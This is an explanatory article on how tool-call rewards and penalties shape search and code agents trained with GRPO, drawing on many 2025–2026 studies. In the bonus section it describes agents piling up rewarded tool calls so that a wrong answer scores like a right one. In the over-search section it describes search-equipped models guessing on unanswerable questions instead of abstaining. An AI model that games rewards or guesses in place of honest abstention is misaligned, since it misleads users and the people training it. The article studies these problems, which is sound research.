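# Rewards and penalties for tool calls in training reasoning agents

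## How search and code agents are trained, and where a reward for tool calls enters

A tool-using reasoning agent is a language model that can call outside programs while it works on a question. The model writes a search query or a few lines of code, and the software around it runs the request and adds the result to the model's context, all the text the model reads before it writes the next word. Each request is one tool call. Calls help with things the model's weights store poorly or not at all, such as obscure facts, recent events and exact arithmetic. They also take time and money, and a useless result adds irrelevant text to the context.

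*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of such agents into three approaches. The first was prompting, in which developers described the tools to an already trained model without changing its weights. The second was supervised training on worked examples of tool use. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and an algorithm makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

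The score is the reward. It usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, and is then called an answer-only reward. Many recipes add a second reward that depends on the tool calls, which may be a bonus for making them, a penalty for making too many, or a separate score for each one. The second reward's effect on an agent depends on how the answer-only reward already affects its calls, which follows from a few details of training.

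### One rollout, step by step

The unit of training is the rollout, one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Two recipes from March 2025, one for search and one for code, set the pattern for much of the later work.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A rollout runs like this:

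1. The model writes some reasoning and then either a query or an answer, each inside its own pair of markers.
2. After a query, the software halts the model, sends the query to the search engine and appends the three best passages to the rollout.
3. The model continues from the longer text, with more reasoning and then another query or an answer.
4. If the model produces neither, the software appends a line telling it to rethink.
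5. The rollout ends at the first answer, or after four actions.

One of their rollouts answers a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The first search returns a passage on the perfume, which names Britney Spears. The second, on her birthplace, returns McComb, Mississippi. The second query depends on the first result, and this kind of dependence is why Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, consider a single lookup insufficient for questions that link several facts. The model then searches a third time, for the location of McComb, before it answers. Jin and colleagues read this last search as self-verification. It is also a redundant call, meaning that the rollout would contain everything the answer needs without it. The second result had already given both city and state, as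 the model notes in its closing reasoning.

The passages sit in the middle of the rollout, but the model did not write them. Training makes tokens (words or pieces of words) more or less likely, and if it treated the passages like the rest, it would teach the model to reproduce Wikipedia. Search-R1 therefore leaves the passages out of the gradient, the calculation that decides how the weights change. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven question sets was 0.431 with this masking and 0.343 without it. In *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026), the model instead writes a short extract of each result and the software deletes the raw result, so only the model's own words remain. Both methods keep the query in the gradient, so a reward can influence the decision to call the tool.

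Code agents are trained similarly. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) trained mathematics models on 28,740 competition problems with access to a Python interpreter. When the model finishes a block of code, the software pauses it, runs the code in an isolated sandbox and inserts the output, which is again excluded from the gradient. If the code fails, the model gets the last line of the error message and can try again if it has calls left. The default limit was one call per rollout, after which the software ignores any further code and the model has to finish in plain text. Li and colleagues set the limit low because calls slow training. An average training step took 118 seconds with no calls allowed, 237 with one and 288 with two. Raising the limit from one call to two added about two percentage points of average accuracy.

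By default, Search-R1 and ToRL reward only the answer. Search-R1 gives 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. ToRL gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Jayadas and colleagues call Search-R1 the reference recipe and, like Kumar and colleagues, compare their own methods against it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) still uses nearly the same prompt, including the line that allows unlimited searches. Most of these experiments use small models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well their numerical results apply to much larger ones.

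### How GRPO turns a reward into an update

A rollout ends with one number, and the training algorithm has to turn that number into a push, up or down, on every token the model wrote. Search-R1's default algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network called a critic to predict the reward from any point in the text, and credits tokens by comparing outcomes with those predictions. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no critic. It samples several rollouts on the same question and compares them with one another. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question, ToRL 16, and the GRPO variant of Search-R1 only 5. The comparison produces the advantage:

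advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of a rollout's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and a larger advantage produces a larger change. The algorithm also clips each update so that one step cannot change the probabilities very much.

If an agent attempts one question four times and never exceeds the call limit, the answer-only reward for each attempt is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

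| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | right | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 6 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would shrink to about ±0.87 if the software divided by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things the estimate depends on. ToRL's rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in offset and scale. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. If only A had been right, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so a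 rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

GRPO in this form gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A stopped after one call and B made three more, but both get +1, so training reinforces B's extra calls as strongly as A's early stop. Kumar and colleagues point out that good and bad searches in the same successful rollout receive identical reinforcement, and that unnecessary calls on easy questions are reinforced too. *TRACE* (2026) adds that a single advantage per rollout doesn't distinguish calls that found the decisive evidence from calls that added redundant text or led the agent away from an answer it already had.

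The wrong attempts have the opposite problem. D's first search may have been identical to A's, with the same result, and D may have gone wrong only afterwards, but that search still gets +1 in A and −1 in D. *TAPO* (2026), which studies agents that search with both text and images, describes this case, where identical calls are pushed in opposite directions in the same training step. At a moderate threshold, it finds that over half of failing rollouts contain a correctable error of this kind.

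In the example, five calls (A's one and B's four) get +1 and six calls (all D's) get −1, for an average of about −0.09 per call. The update therefore slightly discourages tool calls, although both right answers used a tool and the attempt without one failed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies negative average credit on tool-call tokens as a general problem under GRPO and corrects it by adding the same offset to all such tokens in a group. The simple count slightly exaggerates the effect, because C's −1 also makes answering without a call less likely. In addition, Search-R1's version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout, so a long rollout like D has no more total weight than a short one.

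### When one more call pays

Suppose an agent is partway through a rollout and could either answer now or make one more call and then answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Making the call raises the expected reward if

(gain in the chance of a right answer) + (bonus for the call) − (penalty for the call) > 0

Agents don't calculate this sum themselves, but training pushes them toward whichever choice comes out better in it, because rollouts that make that choice score higher on average.

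Under an answer-only reward, the bonus and penalty are zero, so any call that improves the chance of a right answer raises the expected reward. A call that doesn't change that chance has no effect on the expected reward. With a penalty of 0.1, a call raises the expected reward only if it improves the chance by more than ten percentage points. A call that lifts it from 60% to 75% therefore still helps, while one that lifts it from 90% to 95% lowers the expected reward. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent also gains by making calls that leave its chances unchanged or lower them by less than ten points. If the penalty is larger than the gain from any call, the best policy is to make none.

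The same penalty can carry different weight in different recipes. In ToRL, the reward for a right answer is 2 higher than for a wrong one, so a penalty of 0.1 is equivalent to five percentage points of accuracy, rather than the ten it would be on a 0-to-1 scale. GRPO also changes the penalty's weight by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts. Fang and Sun (2026) point out in *AdaTIR* that when every attempt in a group is right, their rewards differ only in the call penalty, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into a large advantage.

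The rule also assumes that the rollouts include the attempts that must be compared. If every sampled attempt at a question makes at least two calls, the group contains no evidence that one call would have been enough, whatever the penalty.

### Bonus, penalty or a score for each call

A call bonus is extra reward for making tool calls, added to a rollout's total reward before GRPO compares the rollouts in a group. R1-Searcher, another search recipe from 2025, uses one in its first stage of training. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, only differences between rollouts count. A flat bonus for using the tool at least once therefore has no effect on a question where every rollout already uses it.

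A penalty for tool calls enters at the same point as a reward for them, but with the opposite sign. It can be a fixed amount per call, or it can start only when the number of calls exceeds some allowance. It can also depend on an estimate of how many calls the question needs, as in the OTC-PO method from *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025).

A score for each call can apply to that call's tokens alone, so training can encourage one call in a rollout and discourage another. Under ordinary GRPO, no change to the rollout's total reward can do this. Kumar and colleagues train a critic to estimate the chance of a right answer at each stage of a rollout, and they use the change in that estimate over each stretch of text as that stretch's advantage. This is an attempt to measure the gain in the rule above separately for each call.

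*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates three decisions a search agent makes: whether and when to search, how to phrase the query, and how to use the results. A bonus or penalty on the number of calls directly affects the decision whether to search, but the agent still depends on the reward for the answer to learn how to phrase queries and use results.

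Some rewards depend on the quality of tool calls rather than their number. Li and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward of any ToRL rollout containing code that failed to run, reasoning that working code and right answers tend to go together. Accuracy did not improve, and they left the penalty out of the default recipe. They suspect it encouraged overly simple code, which avoids errors but fails to solve hard problems.

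The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) combines several of these ideas in its reward for models that do software, terminal and mathematics tasks. A rollout gets 1 if the result passes the task's check, such as a suite of unit tests, and 0 if it fails. An agent that stops before a minimum number of tool calls gets −0.1, which works like a bonus for making calls up to that minimum. This check comes before the test of the result, and the first failed check determines the reward, so a correct solution that took too few calls also gets −0.1. Calls that produce an error get a penalty of 0.05, which applies only to the tokens of the failing step.

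### Accuracy, average calls and tool productivity

Three measures recur in the experiments. Accuracy is the share of questions the agent answers correctly, which for search usually means that its answer exactly matches a reference answer. Average tool calls is the number of calls per question. Tool productivity, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. The later version of their paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, specifies that both totals cover the whole test set. A ratio for each question would be undefined whenever the agent made no call.

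The four attempts above, treated as a test set, have an accuracy of 50%, an average of 2.75 calls per attempt and a productivity of 2 ÷ 11, or about 0.18.

Productivity measures correct answers per search, so a less accurate system can score higher by searching less. When Wang and colleagues retrained Search-R1 with a 7-billion-parameter model, it answered 44.9% of Natural Questions correctly with 3.28 searches per question, a productivity of 0.136. A plain pipeline that always searches once before answering got 34.9% right, a productivity of 0.349.

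The ratio also becomes unstable when calls are rare. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Fang and Sun's answer-only baseline with 7 billion parameters scored 91.0% with 0.83 calls per question, and the same model trained with their call penalty scored 92.8% with 0.02. Productivity rises from about 1.1 correct answers per call to about 46, while accuracy rises by less than two points. Rounding matters at that level, since an average that rounds to 0.02 could give a productivity anywhere from about 37 to 62. Some tables also calculate the ratio from accuracy in percent, which multiplies every figure by a hundred. For example, Fang and Sun list 66.6 for a model that gets 33.3% right with half a call per question.

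Even the number of calls depends on how they are counted. The tool interface of the newer Qwen3 models lets an agent issue several calls at once and put a list of queries in a single search call, so an agent could search more without raising the count. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* runs only the first query in each search call and tells the model which queries were ignored, so that each call makes one retrieval.

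## How many calls an agent learns to make when only the answer is rewarded

An answer-only reward doesn't depend on tool calls, but training with it still changes how many calls an agent makes. In some experiments the number triples, and in others it falls by more than 80%. The direction depends mainly on whether rollouts that use the tool reach the right answer more often than rollouts that don't.

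### Why calls tend to multiply

The rule for one more call predicts that an answer-only reward will push an agent to make more calls, because any gain in accuracy raises the expected reward. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* and note that a gain of 0.0001, or one more right answer in ten thousand attempts, is enough.

GRPO samples too few rollouts per question to detect a gain that small. High call counts more likely come from generalisation. Calls help a lot on some questions, so the agent learns to make them, and because the same weights handle all questions, it also makes them where they make no difference. An answer-only reward doesn't penalise these extra calls.

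Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The models first learned from worked examples, then trained with an answer-only reward and up to 16 calls per rollout. On problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues used each model's worked-example stage to estimate the most calls a problem could reasonably need, and the trained models exceeded that estimate.

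The same training run led the 32-billion-parameter model to make more calls on harder problems and fewer on easier ones. From the original model to the fully trained one, calls per question on the 2025 AIME rose from 1.4 to 4.1, and accuracy rose from 15% to 55%. On the much easier GSM8K problems, calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5, while accuracy rose from 91% to 94%. Part of each change comes from the worked examples, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the reinforcement learning. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a smaller rise on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from below one working call per rollout to about one.

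### Searches the agent does not need

The upward pressure on tool calls is clearest in search agents. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with an answer-only reward and tracked two forms of over-search. The first was searching when the model already knew the answer. Rollouts with no searches almost disappeared by training step 50. The second was continuing to search after the agent had enough evidence, and these redundant calls grew to about 50% of all searches.

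They then tested the finished agents on seven sets of factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter answer-only agent averaged 2.94 searches per question and got 50.2% right, compared with 29.1% for the original model answering from memory. But the agent also searched on every question that the original model could answer without searching, as did the answer-only agents built from two smaller models.

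Tang and colleagues found two problems with using a fixed penalty to reduce searching. First, the set of questions that need a search changes during training. The share that the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a limit that suits the early agent is wrong for the later one. Second, a fixed penalty did worse than the answer-only reward. Searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell with them, and training collapsed around step 250. This result comes from one penalty in one set-up, so other fixed penalties may not fail in this way.

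Their own method, SAAS, re-estimates during training which questions need a search:

1. For each question, the software samples eight rollouts, four with the search engine and four without.
2. If at least two of the four rollouts without search are right, the question needs no search. Every search in a right rollout then costs 0.05.
3. If all four without search are wrong and at least one with search is right, the question needs search. The software finds the fewest searches in any right rollout and charges 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
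4. In all other cases searches are free.

The reward for the answer is F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The search penalty applies only when the overlap is perfect, so a rollout with a wrong answer gains nothing by searching less. GRPO computes advantages separately for rollouts with and without search. Training uses the answer reward alone until the agent's validation score stops improving, then adds the penalty.

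A penalty of 0.05 per search is small next to a reward of 1, but it can produce the large advantages that Fang and Sun describe for groups in which every attempt is right. Suppose all four rollouts with search answer a no-search question correctly, using one, one, two and three searches. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and their advantages are about +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.

| Model | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, answer-only | Searches, SAAS | Known questions searched, SAAS |
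|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 | 47.5% |

The last column gives the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent still searched. All three agents rewarded only for their answers searched on 100% of these questions. Tool productivity for the 7-billion-parameter model roughly tripled, from 0.17 to 0.50. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, mostly on questions that link several facts. That model lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but none on TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough.

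SAAS's accuracy also depends on its settings. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. It fell to 42.8% when they sorted the questions only once, using the original model. Requiring one, three or four correct rollouts instead of two lowered accuracy by two to three points. Each of these drops is larger than the 0.7-point difference between SAAS and the answer-only agent.

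The reward alone does not determine the number of searches either. On Natural Questions, Tang and colleagues measured 1.24 searches per question for the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 and 2.32 for their own agent of the same size. Wang and colleagues had measured 3.28 for their retrained Search-R1. All three agents were trained with answer-only rewards.

### What over-search costs in finished models

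Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured the downsides of extra searches by testing nine general-purpose models with and without a search tool. The models had very different training, so the study shows how common over-search is but not what causes it.

Xie and colleagues built a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. Each unanswerable question is paired with an answerable one of similar topic and length. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, for example by admitting uncertainty or asking for the missing detail.

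Their cost measure, Tokens Per Correctness, divides the total cost of all questions by the number of correct responses, where a proper abstention counts as correct. The cost of one question is

tokens generated + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches

The weights follow typical commercial prices. A response that generates 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and makes two searches costs 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. Retrieved passages count as tokens read, so each search adds the cost of reading them to its own 500.

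With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and Tokens Per Correctness doubled from 382 to 765. Xie and colleagues report the first two changes in relative terms, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstention. With search, it abstained on only 27.5% of unanswerable questions. The other eight models fell from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average, a drop of about 2.5 points, compared with 7 for all nine.

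An answer-only reward could produce this pattern. A recipe like Search-R1 trains on questions with a reference answer and gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. Xie and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they found that search results rarely give a model reason to abstain. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. When all the retrieved documents indicated this, the models abstained about 90% of the time or more.

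They also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Averaged over both halves of the test, accuracy was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three. With up to 19 searches, accuracy was 60.1%, and each correct response cost almost twice as much as with up to three. Abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19.

Xie and colleagues counted excess searches directly by taking questions that six models got right and removing searches from the end of each rollout until the response became wrong. The models had made 0.62 searches per question and needed 0.36, an excess of 70.5%. The measure leaves out every question the models got wrong, where long and fruitless searching may be most common.

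They tried four remedies that need no training:

| Change | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | Tokens Per Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstaining in the prompt | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Documents stating that the answer is unknown, added to the search corpus | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

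The three prompt changes improved abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. Adding documents had little effect, perhaps because the search engine ranked them below the many ordinary ones. Even with the best prompt, the models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

### When calls almost disappear

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite trend in *OPENTHINKIMG*. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that reads images, to answer questions about charts using tools that could read text in the image, zoom in, mark points and draw reference lines. The model first learned from 2,942 worked examples, half with tool calls and half with plain reasoning. It then trained for 500 steps with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

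Tool calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 by steps 250 to 300, and stayed there. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions rose from 45.7% after the worked examples to 59.4%. The agent's outputs grew from about 66 tokens to about 85.

Su and colleagues interpret the fall as a gain in efficiency, with the agent learning to call a tool only when it clearly helps. But their reward does not penalize calls, and a useless call that does no harm would not lower a rollout's score. The number of calls must therefore have fallen because rollouts containing them ended in wrong answers more often, or because of a side effect of GRPO, which can give tool-call tokens negative credit on average.

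The result is close to call-count collapse, in which training ends with an agent that makes almost no tool calls, but here accuracy improved. A version trained without the tools' visual output reached only 51.6%, so the tools seem to have added nearly eight points, even though by the end the agent called them on at most about one question in eight. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) gives evidence that tools can help an agent learn early in training even if it rarely calls them at the end, which may explain this.

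The remaining calls can also improve as the count falls, which the count alone doesn't show. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separately measures how much accuracy calls to a crop-and-zoom tool add and how much they remove. Answer-only training of Qwen2.5-VL kept some of the gain and reduced the harm. In Qwen3-VL, which started with more skill at cropping, both the gain and the harm shrank.

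### What decides the direction

The clearest account of the two directions comes from Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*. For a single question, let I be the share of rollouts that call a tool at least once, C the accuracy of those rollouts and D the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then

A = I × C + (1 − I) × D

In an idealised version of answer-only training, the probability of each rollout grows at a rate equal to its reward minus A. The tool-using rollouts as a group therefore grow at the rate C − A, which equals (1 − I) × (C − D). Multiplying by their share gives

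rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

Tool use grows if C is higher than D and shrinks if C is lower. The factor I × (1 − I) is largest when half the rollouts use a tool and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. An agent at either extreme changes slowly because it has few rollouts of the other kind to learn from.

This fits Tang and colleagues' results on search. Searching raises accuracy on obscure facts, so the agent searches more often until it does so in nearly every rollout. The share of questions it could answer unaided then doubles, but it almost never tries to answer without searching, so it has little chance to learn that it can.

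To test the idea, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter image model, access to a zoom tool and a Python interpreter. They made three sets of 2,000 worked examples, each with 1,500 tool-using examples and the same 500 without tools. The tool-using examples had one call each in the first set, two to three in the second, and at least four in the third. They trained a model on each set, then trained all three models further in the same way, rewarding only the answer.

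| Calls per worked example | Right when using tools, before | Right without tools, before | Questions with a call, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 59% | 60% | 68%, then 75% |
| 2 to 3 | about 37% | 62% | 59%, then 21% |
| 4 or more | about 24% | 64% | 51%, then 5% |

The "right when using tools" column is a rough estimate from the published averages. It assumes that a rollout without calls succeeds as often as the same model with its tools switched off. If the models called tools mainly on hard questions, the estimate makes the tools look worse than they were. Even so, the pattern matches the equation, since tool use persisted where it was about as good as plain reasoning and fell sharply where it was much worse.

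The agents' final accuracy barely differed, at 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%, although one called tools on three questions in four and another on one in twenty.

The worked examples with many calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the single-call set. Hu and colleagues suspected that this led to badly aimed calls. They kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the training text, and repeated the experiment. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Access to the tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas before it had lowered accuracy by 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.4%, so the length of the reasoning explains less than half of the improvement.

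An agent's earlier training can also affect how many calls it makes later. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents trained with the same answer-only reward. An agent without earlier tool training stayed near one call per question, while an agent first trained with rewards for tool use made three to five.

The equation covers only whether a rollout calls a tool at all. Similar logic applies to the number of further calls, since rollouts that make three searches compete against those that make two, but the differences in accuracy are smaller and the outcome is harder to predict. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents under answer-only rewards keep searching when the evidence is weak or the query is poor, and also stop when another search would still help.

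### How much over-calling exists beforehand

Models already over-call to some extent before any of this training. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where calling a tool is a mistake. For example, when a user asks for a song on Spotify without naming the song or the device, the model should ask for both. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that required one, but were right in only 2% to 42% of the cases that required no call.

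Shi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find one set of features that is more active before a tool call and another that is more active before a request for information. If the decision depended only on the balance between the two sets, a model would call a tool half the time when both were equally active. Qwen3.5-4B did so about 89% of the time. All six models called half the time only when the request features were more active than the call features. The test assumes that average activity in the two sets is comparable, which is questionable, but the result held in 34 of 36 variations of the autoencoder.

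They then added a fixed correction to the models' internal activity, just large enough to cancel the measured offset. In the best case, Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.6% on no-call cases and fell from 96.5% to 91.7% on cases requiring a call. The correction did nothing for one Gemma model and made another worse. Instructing the models to ask for missing details was much less selective. In Ministral-3-8B, it raised no-call accuracy by 45 points and lowered call accuracy by 56.

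The offset was already detectable in the pretrained Qwen3.5-4B, before its developers tuned it to follow instructions, so reinforcement learning on final answers cannot be its only source. However, When2Call mostly tests whether a model notices that a request is incomplete, while a search agent has to decide whether to search when it already knows the answer.

Zeng and colleagues came closer to measuring that decision. They selected GSM8K problems that each model solved at least half the time without tools, then gave the models a Python interpreter. Six general-purpose open models made an average of 0.86 calls per problem, and four models trained with reinforcement learning to use code made 1.42. The four trained models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09, and the two groups differ in more than their training.

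Accuracy on these easy problems usually fell when the interpreter was available, by an average of 3.3 points for the four trained models and 14.5 for the six open ones. The true drop is probably somewhat smaller, because Zeng and colleagues chose the problems by the models' scores without tools, and lucky successes inflate those scores.

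## Bonuses for calling a tool

Many models already call tools too often, but some agents start training by answering from memory and never stop. Designers reward tool calls to change that habit. The equation from *PRIOR* implies that the habit can last because an agent that almost never calls a tool has too few rollouts with tool calls to learn their value.

If an agent searches in 1% of its rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a search only about 15% of the time. Under an answer-only reward, the agent learns little from that search unless the query is good, the agent reads the result correctly and some other rollout in the group gets the answer wrong. A call bonus rewards the search regardless of the outcome. If one rollout of 16 searches and the rewards are otherwise equal, that rollout's advantage is about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each. These advantages don't depend on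 the size of the bonus, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

The bonus has no effect in the other 85% of groups, where no rollout searches. It only reinforces a behaviour that already occurs occasionally, so the prompt or some worked examples must first get the agent to try the tool.

### Paying for the first search, then stopping

The best-known example of a call bonus comes from Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer questions that link several facts. Training had two stages:

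1. On 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for following the required format. The answer had no effect on the reward.
2. On 8,148 questions, the search bonus disappeared. The reward was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, with 2 subtracted for a broken format.

In the first stage, a rollout with one search scores 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, and a second search doesn't raise the score. The agent therefore learns to send a query in the right form, and must learn in the second stage what to ask and how to use the results.

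When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage, the Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly. This is the clearest evidence that the bonus was necessary, but they give no accuracy figures for that run and do not report the same failure in Qwen.

With both stages, Llama answered 74.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, according to an automatic grader. The same model scored 39.8% in a standard pipeline that adds retrieved passages to the prompt. On Musique, a question set not used in training, the scores were 28.2% and 9.8%.

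Other training choices also affected how much the agents searched and how well they answered. Training without the hardest questions led to fewer searches and lowered Qwen's average accuracy by two points. Replacing the word-overlap reward with an exact-match reward lowered that average from 60.6% to 39.7%.

Song and colleagues also trained Qwen on 4,768 worked examples, most of which included searches, instead of using reinforcement learning. One test question asked when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained on examples wrongly decided from memory that the king was George III and searched only for the date of his death. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the king, found William IV, and then searched for the date. A bonus for searching at least once would reward both rollouts equally.

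### The four attempts under a bonus

The four attempts from the earlier example show how the form of the bonus matters. The table gives each attempt's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Answer | Tool calls | Answer-only | 0.5 for any call | 0.2 for each call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 1 (+1) | 1.5 (+0.96) | 1.2 (+0.23) |
| B | right | 4 | 1 (+1) | 1.5 (+0.96) | 1.8 (+1.15) |
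| C | wrong | 0 | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1.35) | 0 (−1.61) |
| D | wrong | 6 | 0 (−1) | 0.5 (−0.58) | 1.2 (+0.23) |

The bonus of 0.5 for any call takes the same form as the one in R1-Searcher's first stage, but here it is added to an answer reward. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions with images, also includes a bonus that is the same for one call or many. With the 0.5 bonus, both right answers still have a higher reward than both wrong ones. The average credit per tool call rises from −0.09 to about +0.12, so the update makes calls slightly more likely instead of less likely.

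The uncapped bonus of 0.2 per call does more damage. D, which made six calls and got the answer wrong, scores the same as A, which got it right with one. Training now reinforces D's wrong answer, and reinforces B, which made four calls, five times as strongly as A. Five extra calls add as much reward as a right answer, even if each only adds 1 and 1 on a calculator. If the software allows 16 calls, an agent can collect 3.2 from calls alone.

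*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents that crop and edit images get a bonus for the call alone, they make more calls but the results are no more helpful. The paper infers this from the design of the reward and does not test it separately. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer that earns a reward for scoring goals and an extra one for getting the ball. The rewards for touching the ball add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring.

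Some recipes limit the damage by capping the bonus and attaching a condition to it. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents for long web searches, increases the bonus with the number of calls, up to 30, and multiplies it by the reward for the answer. A wrong answer earns no bonus, even after 30 calls.

Another form gives the bonus only to rollouts that call a tool and answer correctly. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) does this for tools that a question doesn't strictly require. With a bonus of 0.5, the four attempts get rewards of 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. Both correct attempts used a tool, so the bonus only multiplies their reward by 1.5, and GRPO removes that difference in scale.

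Suppose C had been right without calling the tool. An answer-only reward would give A, B and C the same advantage of +0.58. With the bonus, A and B get +0.82 and C gets 0, so training no longer reinforces C's correct answer. Under GRPO, this kind of bonus therefore affects training only on questions that the agent can sometimes answer without the tool, where calls are least necessary.

### Paying only when the question needed a search

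Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Pangu DeepDiver* by giving no bonus on questions that the agent can answer without searching. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to search the live web, using 14 rollouts per question and at most seven rounds of search. Each correct rollout earns 1.0 for its answer, plus another 1.0 if no rollout for that question succeeded without searching.

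The four attempts meet the condition, because C is the only one without a call and it is wrong. The rewards become 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The extra reward leaves the advantages unchanged in every group that qualifies. All the right attempts in such a group searched, so the rule doubles their rewards and adds nothing to the wrong ones. Under the version of GRPO that Shi and colleagues describe, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling. The extra reward can still have an effect because they also reward correct formatting separately, and a right answer now counts for more relative to a formatting error.

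The agents searched more and answered better after reinforcement learning. Before that, both models had learned from worked examples by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

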